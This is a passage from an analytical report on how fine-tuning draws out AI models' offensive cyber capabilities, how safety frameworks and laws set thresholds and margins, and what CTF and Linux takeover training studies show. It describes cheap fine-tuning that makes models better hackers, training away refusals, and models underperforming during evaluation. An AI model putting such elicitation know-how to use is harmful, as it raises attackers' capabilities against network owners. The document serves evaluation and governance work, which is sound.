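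The costs also look more manageable if an institute doesn't fine-tune every model. It could train one that is already public, such as GLM-5.2, on some of the 96 narrow tasks and publish the change in its score on the rest. This would replace "slightly" with a number for at least one model. The result might not apply to the next model, and improvement on narrow tasks might not carry over to cyber ranges. Repeating the test once or twice a year would show whether the gain was fairly steady. If it was, the institutes could add a margin to the scores they publish in the first week.

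## How safety frameworks and laws count fine-tuning

Developers, and later governments, have written rules for when a model needs stronger safeguards. Nearly all of these rules call for evaluations that bring out what a model can really do. Few of them mention fine-tuning, and none of the current ones compared here specifies how much training is enough.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

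### OpenAI asks for fine-tuning when the weights will be public

OpenAI works from two documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its own approach to severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, explains how the company meets Californian and EU law. The second document has three tiers for cyber:

- **Tier 1:** the model helps about as much as public sources do, or gives material technical help with known attack methods.
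- **Tier 2:** the model removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets".
- **Tier 3:** the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when someone gives it only a goal.

Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the High and Critical levels of the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI chooses in advance the test scores that would suggest a model may have reached a tier, then adds expert red-teaming and an overall judgement, so a score alone doesn't determine the tier.

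Under the *Preparedness Framework*, evaluators should approximate what the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could get the model to do. They should use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. How much further they go depends on the access attackers will have. For example, they should fine-tune a model if OpenAI will release its weights. OpenAI did this fine-tuning for gpt-oss. It has no matching rule for closed models, which makes sense if attackers can only send prompts, but not if they steal the weights and can fine-tune the model themselves.

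OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" in its governance framework but gives no figure for them. It treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". The most concrete part is an example of OpenAI treating a model as having crossed a threshold, without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule that out. In December 2025, OpenAI told Axios that it was planning as though every new model could reach the High threshold. A developer that plans this way no longer needs an exact score to decide on safeguards, but it still needs to be able to apply them, which it can't do to weights it has published.

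Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of the company Hugging Face. OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds in September.

### Anthropic went from a fixed budget to an argument

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyber. Anthropic covers cyber in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's SB 53. That law requires developers of the most advanced models to explain how they manage catastrophic risks.

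Anthropic used to specify numbers for elicitation in its policy. Its earlier testing method used 1% of compute for elicitation and called for a sixfold buffer in scale between a model that passed the tests and one that would reach a threshold.

For gpt-oss, a 1% rule would have meant 21,000 chip-hours, or about $42,000 at $2 an hour. That is over a thousand times the Princeton team's $36 and far below the seven-figure budget OpenAI had in mind. Outsiders can easily check a rule like this, but it ties the evaluators' effort to the size of the model rather than to the attacker's resources, which they need to match.

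Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024. Evaluators would instead "match expected efforts of potential adversaries" and estimate informally how much future research might add. Anthropic said that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet say with confidence how large the buffer should be. It had also had trouble following the old rules. It ran some evaluations without basic techniques such as choosing the best of several answers, and in one domain it hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low.

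The 2026 versions are even less specific. They recommend that a developer make a "strong argument" that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic mentions modified weights when discussing theft and insiders, but doesn't tell evaluators to fine-tune. Evaluators can therefore use whatever method is best at the time, but outsiders have less to check, because competent people can disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, but it has to seek outside review only in certain cases, such as when a report on a model that can automate AI research is heavily redacted.

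### Google DeepMind and Meta

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets the cyber threshold at the point where a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm. Under the framework, evaluators should give the model scaffolding and other augmentations to test the systems people are likely to build with it. Fine-tuning would count as such an augmentation, but the framework doesn't require it by name.

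Google DeepMind's margin is an alert threshold, a lower level of performance that warns the company a model might reach the real threshold before the next round of tests. This ties the margin to a definite period, the time between tests. It works less well for an open-weight model, because the company can't recall the released weights if a later test shows that the model has reached the real threshold.

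Meta's framework of February 2025 is the most relevant of the four to open weights, since Meta had published the weights of its Llama models. One of its cyber scenarios is the automated compromise of a corporate network that follows best security practice. Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out such a scenario, which is the critical risk level. It would not release a model at the next level down, high. Under the framework, evaluators should account for the tools and scaffolding that a particular attacker might use, and may consider that attacker's money and computing power.

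The word "uniquely" makes the critical threshold depend on marginal risk. If a rival has already published a model that can break into such a network, a second model with the same ability doesn't uniquely enable the attack, however dangerous it is. Fine-tuning the second model to a higher score might not change that. OpenAI's tiers, by contrast, describe what a model can do regardless of what else is available.

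None of these four companies calls for fine-tuning as plainly as the framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI.

### The EU's code and NIST's guidance

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. Signatories define their own risk tiers, but the code is more specific about elicitation than the company frameworks are. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques that minimise both under-elicitation and the chance of a model deceiving its testers. These techniques include fine-tuning, prompting, scaffolds, tools and more computing at test time. Evaluators must be at least as good at elicitation as the attackers in the relevant risk scenario.

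Under the code, a safety margin should allow for under-elicitation, capabilities that improve after the assessment, and safeguards that turn out weaker than expected.

So an evaluator who follows the code doesn't have to fine-tune every model. But if the scenario involves an attacker who can retrain downloaded weights, prompting alone probably can't match what that attacker could do. The code therefore comes close to requiring fine-tuning for open-weight models.

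METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn the code into a policy. Its sample cyber tier begins when an elicited model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Because the definition refers to an elicited model, a low score on a test without elicitation wouldn't be enough to show that a model was below the tier.

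The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a second draft of its voluntary guidance on misuse risk in January 2025. NIST advises developers to work out who might misuse a model and then test what those people could do with it, including by modifying it. The draft sets no capability threshold, amount of training or numerical margin.

| Framework or guidance | Must evaluators fine-tune? | Attacker to match | Margin |
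|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, if the weights will be public | The attacker in its threat model | No number; may count "can't rule it out" as crossing |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Plausible attackers for each threshold | No number since 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Not by name | People building systems with the model | Alert threshold below the real one |
| Meta | Not by name | The attacker in each scenario | No number |
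| EU code | Named as a technique | Attackers in the risk scenario | Must cover under-elicitation and later gains |
| NIST draft | Not as a fixed rule | The attackers a developer identifies | No number |

### When a modified model becomes a new one

Lawmakers have to decide who is responsible for a model after somebody downloads and retrains it. They have mostly based this decision on computing power, because it is easier to measure than danger.

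The European Commission's guidelines, quoted by METR, treat anything the provider develops from the same large initial training run as part of "the same model's lifecycle". The provider's duty to assess risk therefore continues through every later version.

Under the guidelines of July 2025, anyone else who modifies a model using more than a third of the original model's training compute becomes the provider of a new model and takes on a provider's duties. If they can't find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations for the most capable class of models, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

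For gpt-oss, the threshold of a third of the original training run is 700,000 chip-hours, or about $1.4 million. An attacker who spent $1 million on fine-tuning would stay below it. Normann and colleagues spent $121 training a small model that reliably took over Linux machines, and the Princeton team's eight chip-hours would be about 1/90,000 of the gpt-oss threshold.

A rule based on compute may cover some of the largest fine-tuning runs that teach a model new skills, but it will miss nearly all fine-tuning that draws out skills the model already has, because a single transcript can be enough, as it was to unlock Oak.

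The rule makes sense as a way to decide who has a provider's duties, since it would be unreasonable to put them on every company that adapts a model to answer customers' emails. But it leaves the original developer as the only provider who could have tested for most of the dangerous modifications. If that developer examines only the released version, the cheap modifications may go untested.

California's SB 1047 would have dealt with this more directly. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A fine-tuned copy counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise it was a "derivative" of the original, and the original developer's safety protocol had to address what people might do with it.

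A chip like those used for gpt-oss might perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would take around 21 million chip-hours, ten times gpt-oss's training run. So the original developer would have remained responsible for practically every attacker's version. Critics objected that developers of open models can't control what other people do with them. That's true after release, but it is also a reason to test beforehand what other people could do with them.

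Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The fine-tuning experiments with small models give his objection some support. California's later law, SB 53, also relies on compute. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both original training and later fine-tuning, and sets no separate threshold for modified models.

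### Where elicitation enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Engineers use them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, drafts one for offensive cyber capabilities. It is an *inability* argument, which holds that the model couldn't do the harmful thing even without safeguards, so a refusal is not evidence of safety.

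The argument starts from a broad claim and replaces it with narrower ones until a test can settle them:

1. Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The developer has found the easiest ways the model could cause serious harm, and none of them is an unacceptable risk. One example is a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
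3. CTF challenges and similar tasks are a good substitute for the skills this person would need.
4. On those tasks, the model can't bring the non-expert up to the apprentice's level.
5. The evaluators' results show this.

The inference between the last two steps depends on elicitation. The developer knows that its own evaluators didn't get a high score, and it wants to claim that the attacker couldn't get one either. This requires assuming that the evaluators brought out at least as much of the model's ability as the attacker could. The template calls this kind of supporting assumption a side-claim and requires evidence that the evaluators followed best practice.

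Good prompting and a good scaffold may be enough to support the side-claim if the attacker can only send prompts. If the attacker can retrain the model, the evaluators need a fine-tuning result or a convincing reason why training would add little.

The template also has a place for *defeaters*, which are reasons the evidence might not support a claim. A developer could list as defeaters that the attacker has better training data, that someone publishes a more efficient method, and that the model performed below its ability during training. Each could undermine the fourth claim even if the test results are accurate.

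Writing out the argument also separates two kinds of error. Fine-tuning can strengthen the fifth step but not the third. If CTFs are a bad substitute for attacks on a power company, a model that fails them after a million dollars of training might still be dangerous.

The paper relies on monitoring after deployment to catch new kinds of attack, and on revising the safety case in response. It says the case for an open model will probably need more foresight, which in practice means the developer has to account for future fine-tuning methods in the original argument.

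OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says the company is still working on a framework for them.

### A model two points below the threshold

Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that can solve 50% of a set of hard hacking tasks. A model solves 35%. After the evaluators spend $10,000 on fine-tuning, the model solves 48% of the held-out tasks. These numbers are invented, but a real evaluator could easily face a similar result.

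Both scores are below 50%, so a developer with no safety margin would release the model either way. With a margin of 5 points, the model has to score below 45%, which it does before fine-tuning but not after. With a margin of 20 points, even the untuned score is too high. Fine-tuning therefore changes the decision only if the margin is between 2 and 15 points.

Nobody knows how large a margin a developer would need in order to skip the training. OpenAI's training raised gpt-oss's CTF score by less than the margin of error, while Yang and colleagues' training raised a Qwen model's CyberGym score by 28 points. A margin big enough for the second case would restrict any model that scored above 22%, including many that fine-tuning would hardly improve. Fine-tuning lets the developer measure some of what it would otherwise have to guess.

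Scores vary by chance, which is reason enough to require some margin below the threshold. If the test has 100 tasks, a score of 48% is compatible with a true rate from about 38% to 58%. With 400 tasks, the range is still 43% to 53%. A developer can honestly say only that the best estimate of this model's true rate is below the threshold.

The rest of the decision depends on the attacker. Assume that each doubling of the training budget adds 2 points, at least over the range that matters here:

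| Attacker | Expected score | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who can only send prompts | 35% | 15 points below |
| Group with $1,000 for training | About 41% | 9 points below |
| Group with $10,000, like the evaluators | 48% | 2 points below |
| Group with $1 million | About 61% | 11 points above |

The developer of a closed model could reasonably use the first row to plan for ordinary customers, provided it doesn't let them fine-tune, but it would need the other rows to plan for anyone who steals the weights. With an open-weight model, the people in every row can download the weights. Once the million-dollar group has trained its version, it can put it online, so the customer in the first row may soon have the same model as the group in the last.

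The figures in this table depend heavily on the assumption about doublings. If training mostly brought out existing skill, the score might rise to 47% in the first $1,000 and then barely move, and the million-dollar group might not get much beyond 48% without better data. Readers can't see this difference from the final score alone, so it would help if evaluators published scores from several points during training.

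The companies would probably differ in how they treat this model. OpenAI can't rule out that the model crosses the threshold, so if it followed its own precedent, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Google DeepMind's response would depend on where it had set its alert threshold. If the threshold were 40%, only the fine-tuned score would trigger the alert. Meta would also consider whether someone else's model already made the same attacks possible.

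The margin also has to last until the next test. Suppose better training methods add 1 point a month to what attackers can get out of the model. A developer that tests every six months then needs a margin of 6 points, and this model has 2. If the developer publishes the weights, the margin has to last indefinitely.

### When the untuned model already passes

If the model in the example instead solved 55% of the tasks before any fine-tuning, and the result wasn't due to cheating or a fluke, the evaluators would already know that it is above 50%, which is all they needed to learn from the test. More training might raise the score to 70%, but it couldn't reverse that finding.

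The developer still has to judge whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure. OpenAI notes in its governance framework that some evaluations can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but that a high score on them doesn't prove it has. A model may do well on hacking puzzles but badly on real networks. Fine-tuning on more puzzles won't reveal this, so evaluators need more realistic tests.

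After that, attention moves from what the model can do to what stops people from using it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Fine-tuning can still help test such protections, for example by checking whether customers with fine-tuning access could train the refusals away. It could also show how close the model is to any higher threshold, though OpenAI has no cyber tier above the third.

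OpenAI's Astra went through this change in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. By 1 September OpenAI had run more tests, and its *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model the company has placed at the Critical level.

In between, OpenAI applied its strictest security to Astra because the model *might* be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many training and testing jobs were still on hold in mid-August, and that monitoring used computing equal to roughly 20% of the model use it covered. The precaution turned out to be justified, but a developer that keeps a wide margin will sometimes delay work and use computing in this way for a model that was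 never that dangerous. A fine-tuning test that narrows the uncertainty could take much less time and computing.

AISI's December report on its hardest cyber range, "Zero Energy", provides outside evidence about the same family of models. AISI built the range with stronger security than "The Last Ones" and didn't plant a way in, so a model has to find its own. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High, never solved it.

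GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs on this range, so its true success rate there is very likely above 76%, and fine-tuning could hardly raise it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

The result has limits that more training wouldn't remove. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions may well refuse the same job. The result is still strong evidence that these models can break into a fairly well-protected network by themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess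 their resilience now.

Nobody needs to fine-tune models like these to show that they are dangerous. Fine-tuning is more useful for testing models that fail. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, but few attackers can retrain it because OpenAI holds its weights. Anyone with enough hardware, however, can retrain an open-weight model that fails. Before telling network owners that they are safe from such a model for now, a developer or institute would have to train it on similar attacks and see whether it still failed.

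## What the cyber experiments elicited and what they taught

When a model passes a hacking test only after fine-tuning, five facts help show whether the training elicited the skill or taught it: whether the untuned model could already succeed when given many attempts, how much training it needed, where the information came from, whether the gain carried over to held-out tasks, and which kinds of failure went away. The table gives these facts for the six studies that trained models on puzzles or practice machines. "Not given" means the paper doesn't report it.

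| Study | Untuned model over many attempts | Amount of training | Source of the information | Gain on held-out tasks | Failures that went away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 29 of 36 tasks in ten attempts | 33 successful runs | The model's own successes | Better pass@k curve after five passes, but no drop in failures | None clearly |
| Cryptography study | Pass@8 of 0.10 or 0.35 (the paper gives both) | 250 steps on easy puzzles | Rewards, plus hints in two of three versions | Large on similar puzzles, small elsewhere | Badly formatted answers, code that didn't run |
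| Wallace and colleagues | Curve given, but not which version it describes | 264 challenges; length not given | Rewards; separately, a stronger model's solutions | Within the margin of error | None clearly |
| *CTF-Dojo* | Not given | Up to 486 solutions | Two stronger models, sometimes with human write-ups | From 71 to 103 of 323 | Not given |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Behind the trained model for up to five attempts | Up to 9,464 solutions | Human write-ups, acted out by a stronger model | From 71 to 108 of 323 | Getting stuck, misreading long output (no counts given) |
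| Normann and colleagues | Not given | 2,000 solutions, then 300 steps of reinforcement learning | A stronger model, then rewards | Every run on trained types, 2 runs in 10 on a type left out | Running out of turns |

The biggest gap, shown in the second column, is that none of these six papers reports more than a few attempts for a model that was clearly untuned, whereas the mathematics researchers gave untuned models hundreds of attempts at each problem.

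### Training on the model's own successes

The self-training that Wei and colleagues tried could hardly have done more than elicit abilities the model already had, since it learned only from its own commands and whether they had worked. It seems to have elicited little, because the model stayed unreliable on tasks it could already solve with retries. The model's output also became less varied after ten passes through the data, as you would expect if training had only shifted probability among solutions it already had.

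The training in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* also seems to have mostly elicited skills the model already had. Before training, the Llama model often wrote valid code and then, in the same message, made up an answer instead of waiting for the code to run. This ended the attempt, even if the code would have found the flag. The share of code that ran without errors rose from about 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 training steps. The researchers had to train only on easy puzzles, because the model solved hard ones too rarely to learn from them.

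Fine-tuning may have taught the model some new skill, because the share of puzzles it solved kept rising long after its formatting had improved. Hints can't explain much of the gain, since the version trained without hints reached a pass@8 of 0.88 on similar puzzles, compared with 0.90 for the others.

The gain may be smaller than the 0.80 in the paper's tables. That figure is measured from a starting score of 0.10, which seems to come from a test that also included medium and hard puzzles. Using the introduction's starting score of 0.35 would make the gain a little over 0.5. The weak results on a broader set of CTFs are not very informative either, because 95 of those 120 challenges came with files that the agent couldn't process well.

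### OpenAI's flat result

Wallace and colleagues found almost no gain in hacking ability from fine-tuning. This makes it unlikely that there was a lot of hidden skill that was easy to elicit, but it is otherwise weak evidence that fine-tuning either elicits existing skill or teaches new skill.

OpenAI's flat score is less surprising when compared with the two studies in which reinforcement learning worked. The cryptography model and the Linux model of Normann and colleagues were small, and their final tests mostly used new versions of tasks they had practised. OpenAI started with a model that already had extensive training as an agent, and tested it on harder challenges than it had trained on. Either difference could explain the flat score, and no study has varied one while holding the other fixed.

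OpenAI's pass@k curve could have helped, but OpenAI doesn't say in the text whether it describes the original gpt-oss or a fine-tuned version. If it describes the original, the model could already solve more challenges given enough attempts, and training failed to make it solve them reliably. Otherwise, we still don't know what the original could solve given that many attempts.

OpenAI used similar reasoning to skip malicious fine-tuning for AI self-improvement, the third risk it tracks. It argued that the released model's earlier training had probably left only a small gap between its scores and its real ability. The cyber result fits that argument but is too ambiguous to support it strongly.

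### Training on outside solutions

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* contains signs that training both elicited existing ability and taught new ability. Its largest model solved 32 more challenges after training. About 16 of these came from InterCode, the school-level set, where its score rose from 65.9% to 83.5%. Wei and colleagues raised the score of an older Qwen model of the same size from 55% to 81% on part of InterCode just by giving it ten attempts. The comparison is rough because the models and scaffolds differed, but it suggests that the untuned model could have solved most of those 16 challenges with a few retries, and that training mainly made it more reliable.

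Results on the practice challenges suggest that the model was missing some knowledge. Before training, the same model solved 17.2% of the 658 challenges unaided and 24.3%, or about 47 more, when its prompt included a human write-up for the 150 challenges that had one. The model could carry out some approaches that it hadn't found by itself, so demonstrations of those approaches may well have taught it something.

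Zhuo and colleagues compared trained and untuned models over several attempts, but they stopped too early to settle the question. On the university-level NYU challenges, their trained 14-billion-parameter model solved 7.7% in one attempt. The untuned model solved 2.0% in one attempt and 3.0% in two. On average, each further attempt adds no more to the solve rate than the one before it, so the untuned model, which was given five attempts, would have needed at least seven to reach 7.7%.

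Turning each write-up into three simulated solutions instead of one raised the 14-billion-parameter model's NYU score from 5.7% to 9.9%. The first simulation could already have included any technique in the write-up, so some of the gain probably came from more practice at working through a challenge. However, a model may also need to see a technique several times to learn it.

The gains in both CTF studies therefore seem to come partly from eliciting existing capability and partly from teaching new skills. Eliciting probably explains more of the gain on school-level challenges than on the harder ones, where teaching may have contributed more.

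Normann and colleagues have the most detailed evidence. They trained a student model on demonstrations from a teacher model. The student succeeded in 73.2% of validation runs when the teacher had seen only what the student would see, and in 65.2% when the teacher had been given hidden information about the solution. This suggests that the student did not mainly lack answers, because the informed teacher's demonstrations would then have worked at least as well. Without the teacher's written reasoning, the 73.2% success rate fell to 56.4%. The student seems to have gained a lot from seeing how the teacher explored and recovered from mistakes.

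The trained model also drew on knowledge that the training hadn't supplied. In one type of task, the model has to misuse an ordinary program that runs with administrator rights. The training tasks covered 24 such programs but none of the ones in the final test, and the trained model still succeeded every time.

After imitation, the model still failed often on two types of task it had practised, because it tried too few passwords or ran out of turns. Reinforcement learning fixed both problems. On the type of weakness left out of training, raising the model's limit from 20 turns to 60 increased its successes from two runs in ten to only three. The imitation stage therefore seems to have both elicited existing capability and taught new skills, while reinforcement learning seems to have mostly elicited what the model could already do.

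The results of the two studies on real software also varied. Lbath and colleagues' training looks like mostly eliciting in the smaller Gemma model and a mix of eliciting and teaching in the larger one. Yang and colleagues' result remains unclear without a test of the original model using their written procedure.

### If an attacker cares only about cost

An attacker has no reason to care whether fine-tuning brought out a latent skill or taught a new one. The Linux model that Normann and colleagues trained for about $121 takes over a practice machine equally well either way. On this view, evaluators should measure how much it costs to reach each score and drop the distinction.

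The definitions lend this view some support. Li and Liu count a behavior as accessible if the model can produce it within a limited budget, so with a larger budget, the same gain might count as elicited rather than taught. Donoway and colleagues' measure, excess description length, can also be read as a kind of effort, counted in bits.

But one evaluator may need far more or less effort than others to produce a skill, and knowing where the skill came from helps to predict the difference. A taught skill can suddenly take much less effort to reproduce when somebody publishes the training material or automates its production. Setting up an old CTF challenge as a working environment can take an expert an hour, so the 658 in *CTF-Dojo* might have taken about four months of full-time work, whereas the automated pipeline took half a second per challenge. An evaluator who knows that a capability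 depends on such material can watch for its release and revise the risk estimate.

The distinction also affects who is responsible. Wei and colleagues note that US liability law may require considering the modifications people could foreseeably make to a model. If a model becomes dangerous by training on its own successes, its developer is the obvious party to hold responsible for the capability. If the training combines human write-ups with another company's model, others contributed too. Some developers already restrict this use of their models, which is why the CTF-Dojo team avoided OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Still, showing that somebody else taught the skill doesn't clear the original developer of responsibility. If the material is public and works on almost any decent model, the developer could have foreseen that someone would use it.

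A developer also needs to distinguish eliciting a skill from teaching it when deciding whether removing training data could help. Latent hacking skill must come from the model's earlier training, so leaving out some of the data used there might prevent it. Removing data does much less against an attacker who can supply the missing material through fine-tuning.

The Linux experiment suggests that such a gap might not last long. Normann and colleagues left one attack type out of training, and 2,000 demonstrations of other types didn't make up for the base model's apparent lack of knowledge about it. But after 200 demonstrations of each trained type, followed by reinforcement learning, the model succeeded on those types every time. An attacker might need only a similar number of demonstrations for the missing type.

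Removing part of the training data on a subject may have little effect. OpenAI cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's initial training by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that it did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training had no such cut. Removing hacking data also can't do much if the main obstacle is poor working habits, as it often was for gpt-oss on CTFs.

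The objection does hold when an evaluator is checking a threshold for a defined attacker, such as a group with $10,000, public data and three months. Only the score that group could reach matters, so evaluators should use any solutions the group could get, including a stronger model's, and count the whole gain, even if all of it came from teaching. The Princeton rule against outside help would be a mistake in this kind of test.

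### What an evaluation should report

Evaluators should publish scores after several amounts of training, starting with a very small one. Intermediate scores give a hint about whether the training elicited a capability or taught it, and they help evaluators avoid missing the model's best performance. Normann and colleagues tested their model after every 100 steps of reinforcement learning, under four reward schemes. In all four, success on validation tasks peaked between steps 200 and 400 and then fell, while success on the training tasks stayed high. The largest drop, from 90% to 75%, came under a scheme with a bonus for finishing in fewer turns. The model had learned to try familiar attacks before it had evidence that they would work. Testing only the final version under that scheme would have understated what the training could achieve by 15 percentage points.

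The untuned model also has to be tested fairly, because its score depends on the prompt. When Normann and colleagues later repeated their evaluation with three prompts, the untuned model scored between 21.7% and 42.1%, while the fully trained model scored between 88.3% and 91.7%. Training therefore seems to add nearly 50 percentage points with the best prompt for the untuned model and nearly 70 with the worst.

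Where they can afford it, evaluators should also give the untuned model hundreds of attempts, because estimates from a few attempts depend heavily on the formula. Wei and colleagues cite one for the average score over a set of tasks, in which a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data:

pass@k ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))

The formula that Wallace and colleagues fitted to their CTF scores has a different shape. Both formulas can match the Princeton averages exactly, with 19.8 tasks solved in one attempt and 29.0 in ten. But for 100 attempts, the first formula predicts that about 33 of the 36 tasks will be solved, and the second predicts nearly 35. The first leaves more than twice as many tasks unsolved, and those are the tasks on which a later success would look most like a newly taught skill.

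Reports should list every source of training material, including material the researchers later removed. The CTF-Dojo team removed human write-ups from its finished training examples and checked a fifth of them by hand for traces of the write-ups. But if the teacher model found a solution only because it had read a write-up, the solution still contains the human's idea. Li and Liu argue that comparisons between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are ill-defined unless researchers say where the demonstrations came from. It would also help to count each type of failure before and after training, as the Princeton team did.

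Comparison models should get the same training as the model being tested. Normann and colleagues found that their trained model, with 4 billion parameters, beat an untuned Gemma with 31 billion by 93.3% to 80.8%. This doesn't show which model would score higher if both were trained. Zhuo and colleagues gave several models the same training, and their ranking changed. An older Qwen model with 32 billion parameters started at 23.2% on their CTF tests, slightly ahead of a newer one of the same size at 22.0%. After training, the older model scored 27.9% and the newer one 33.4%.
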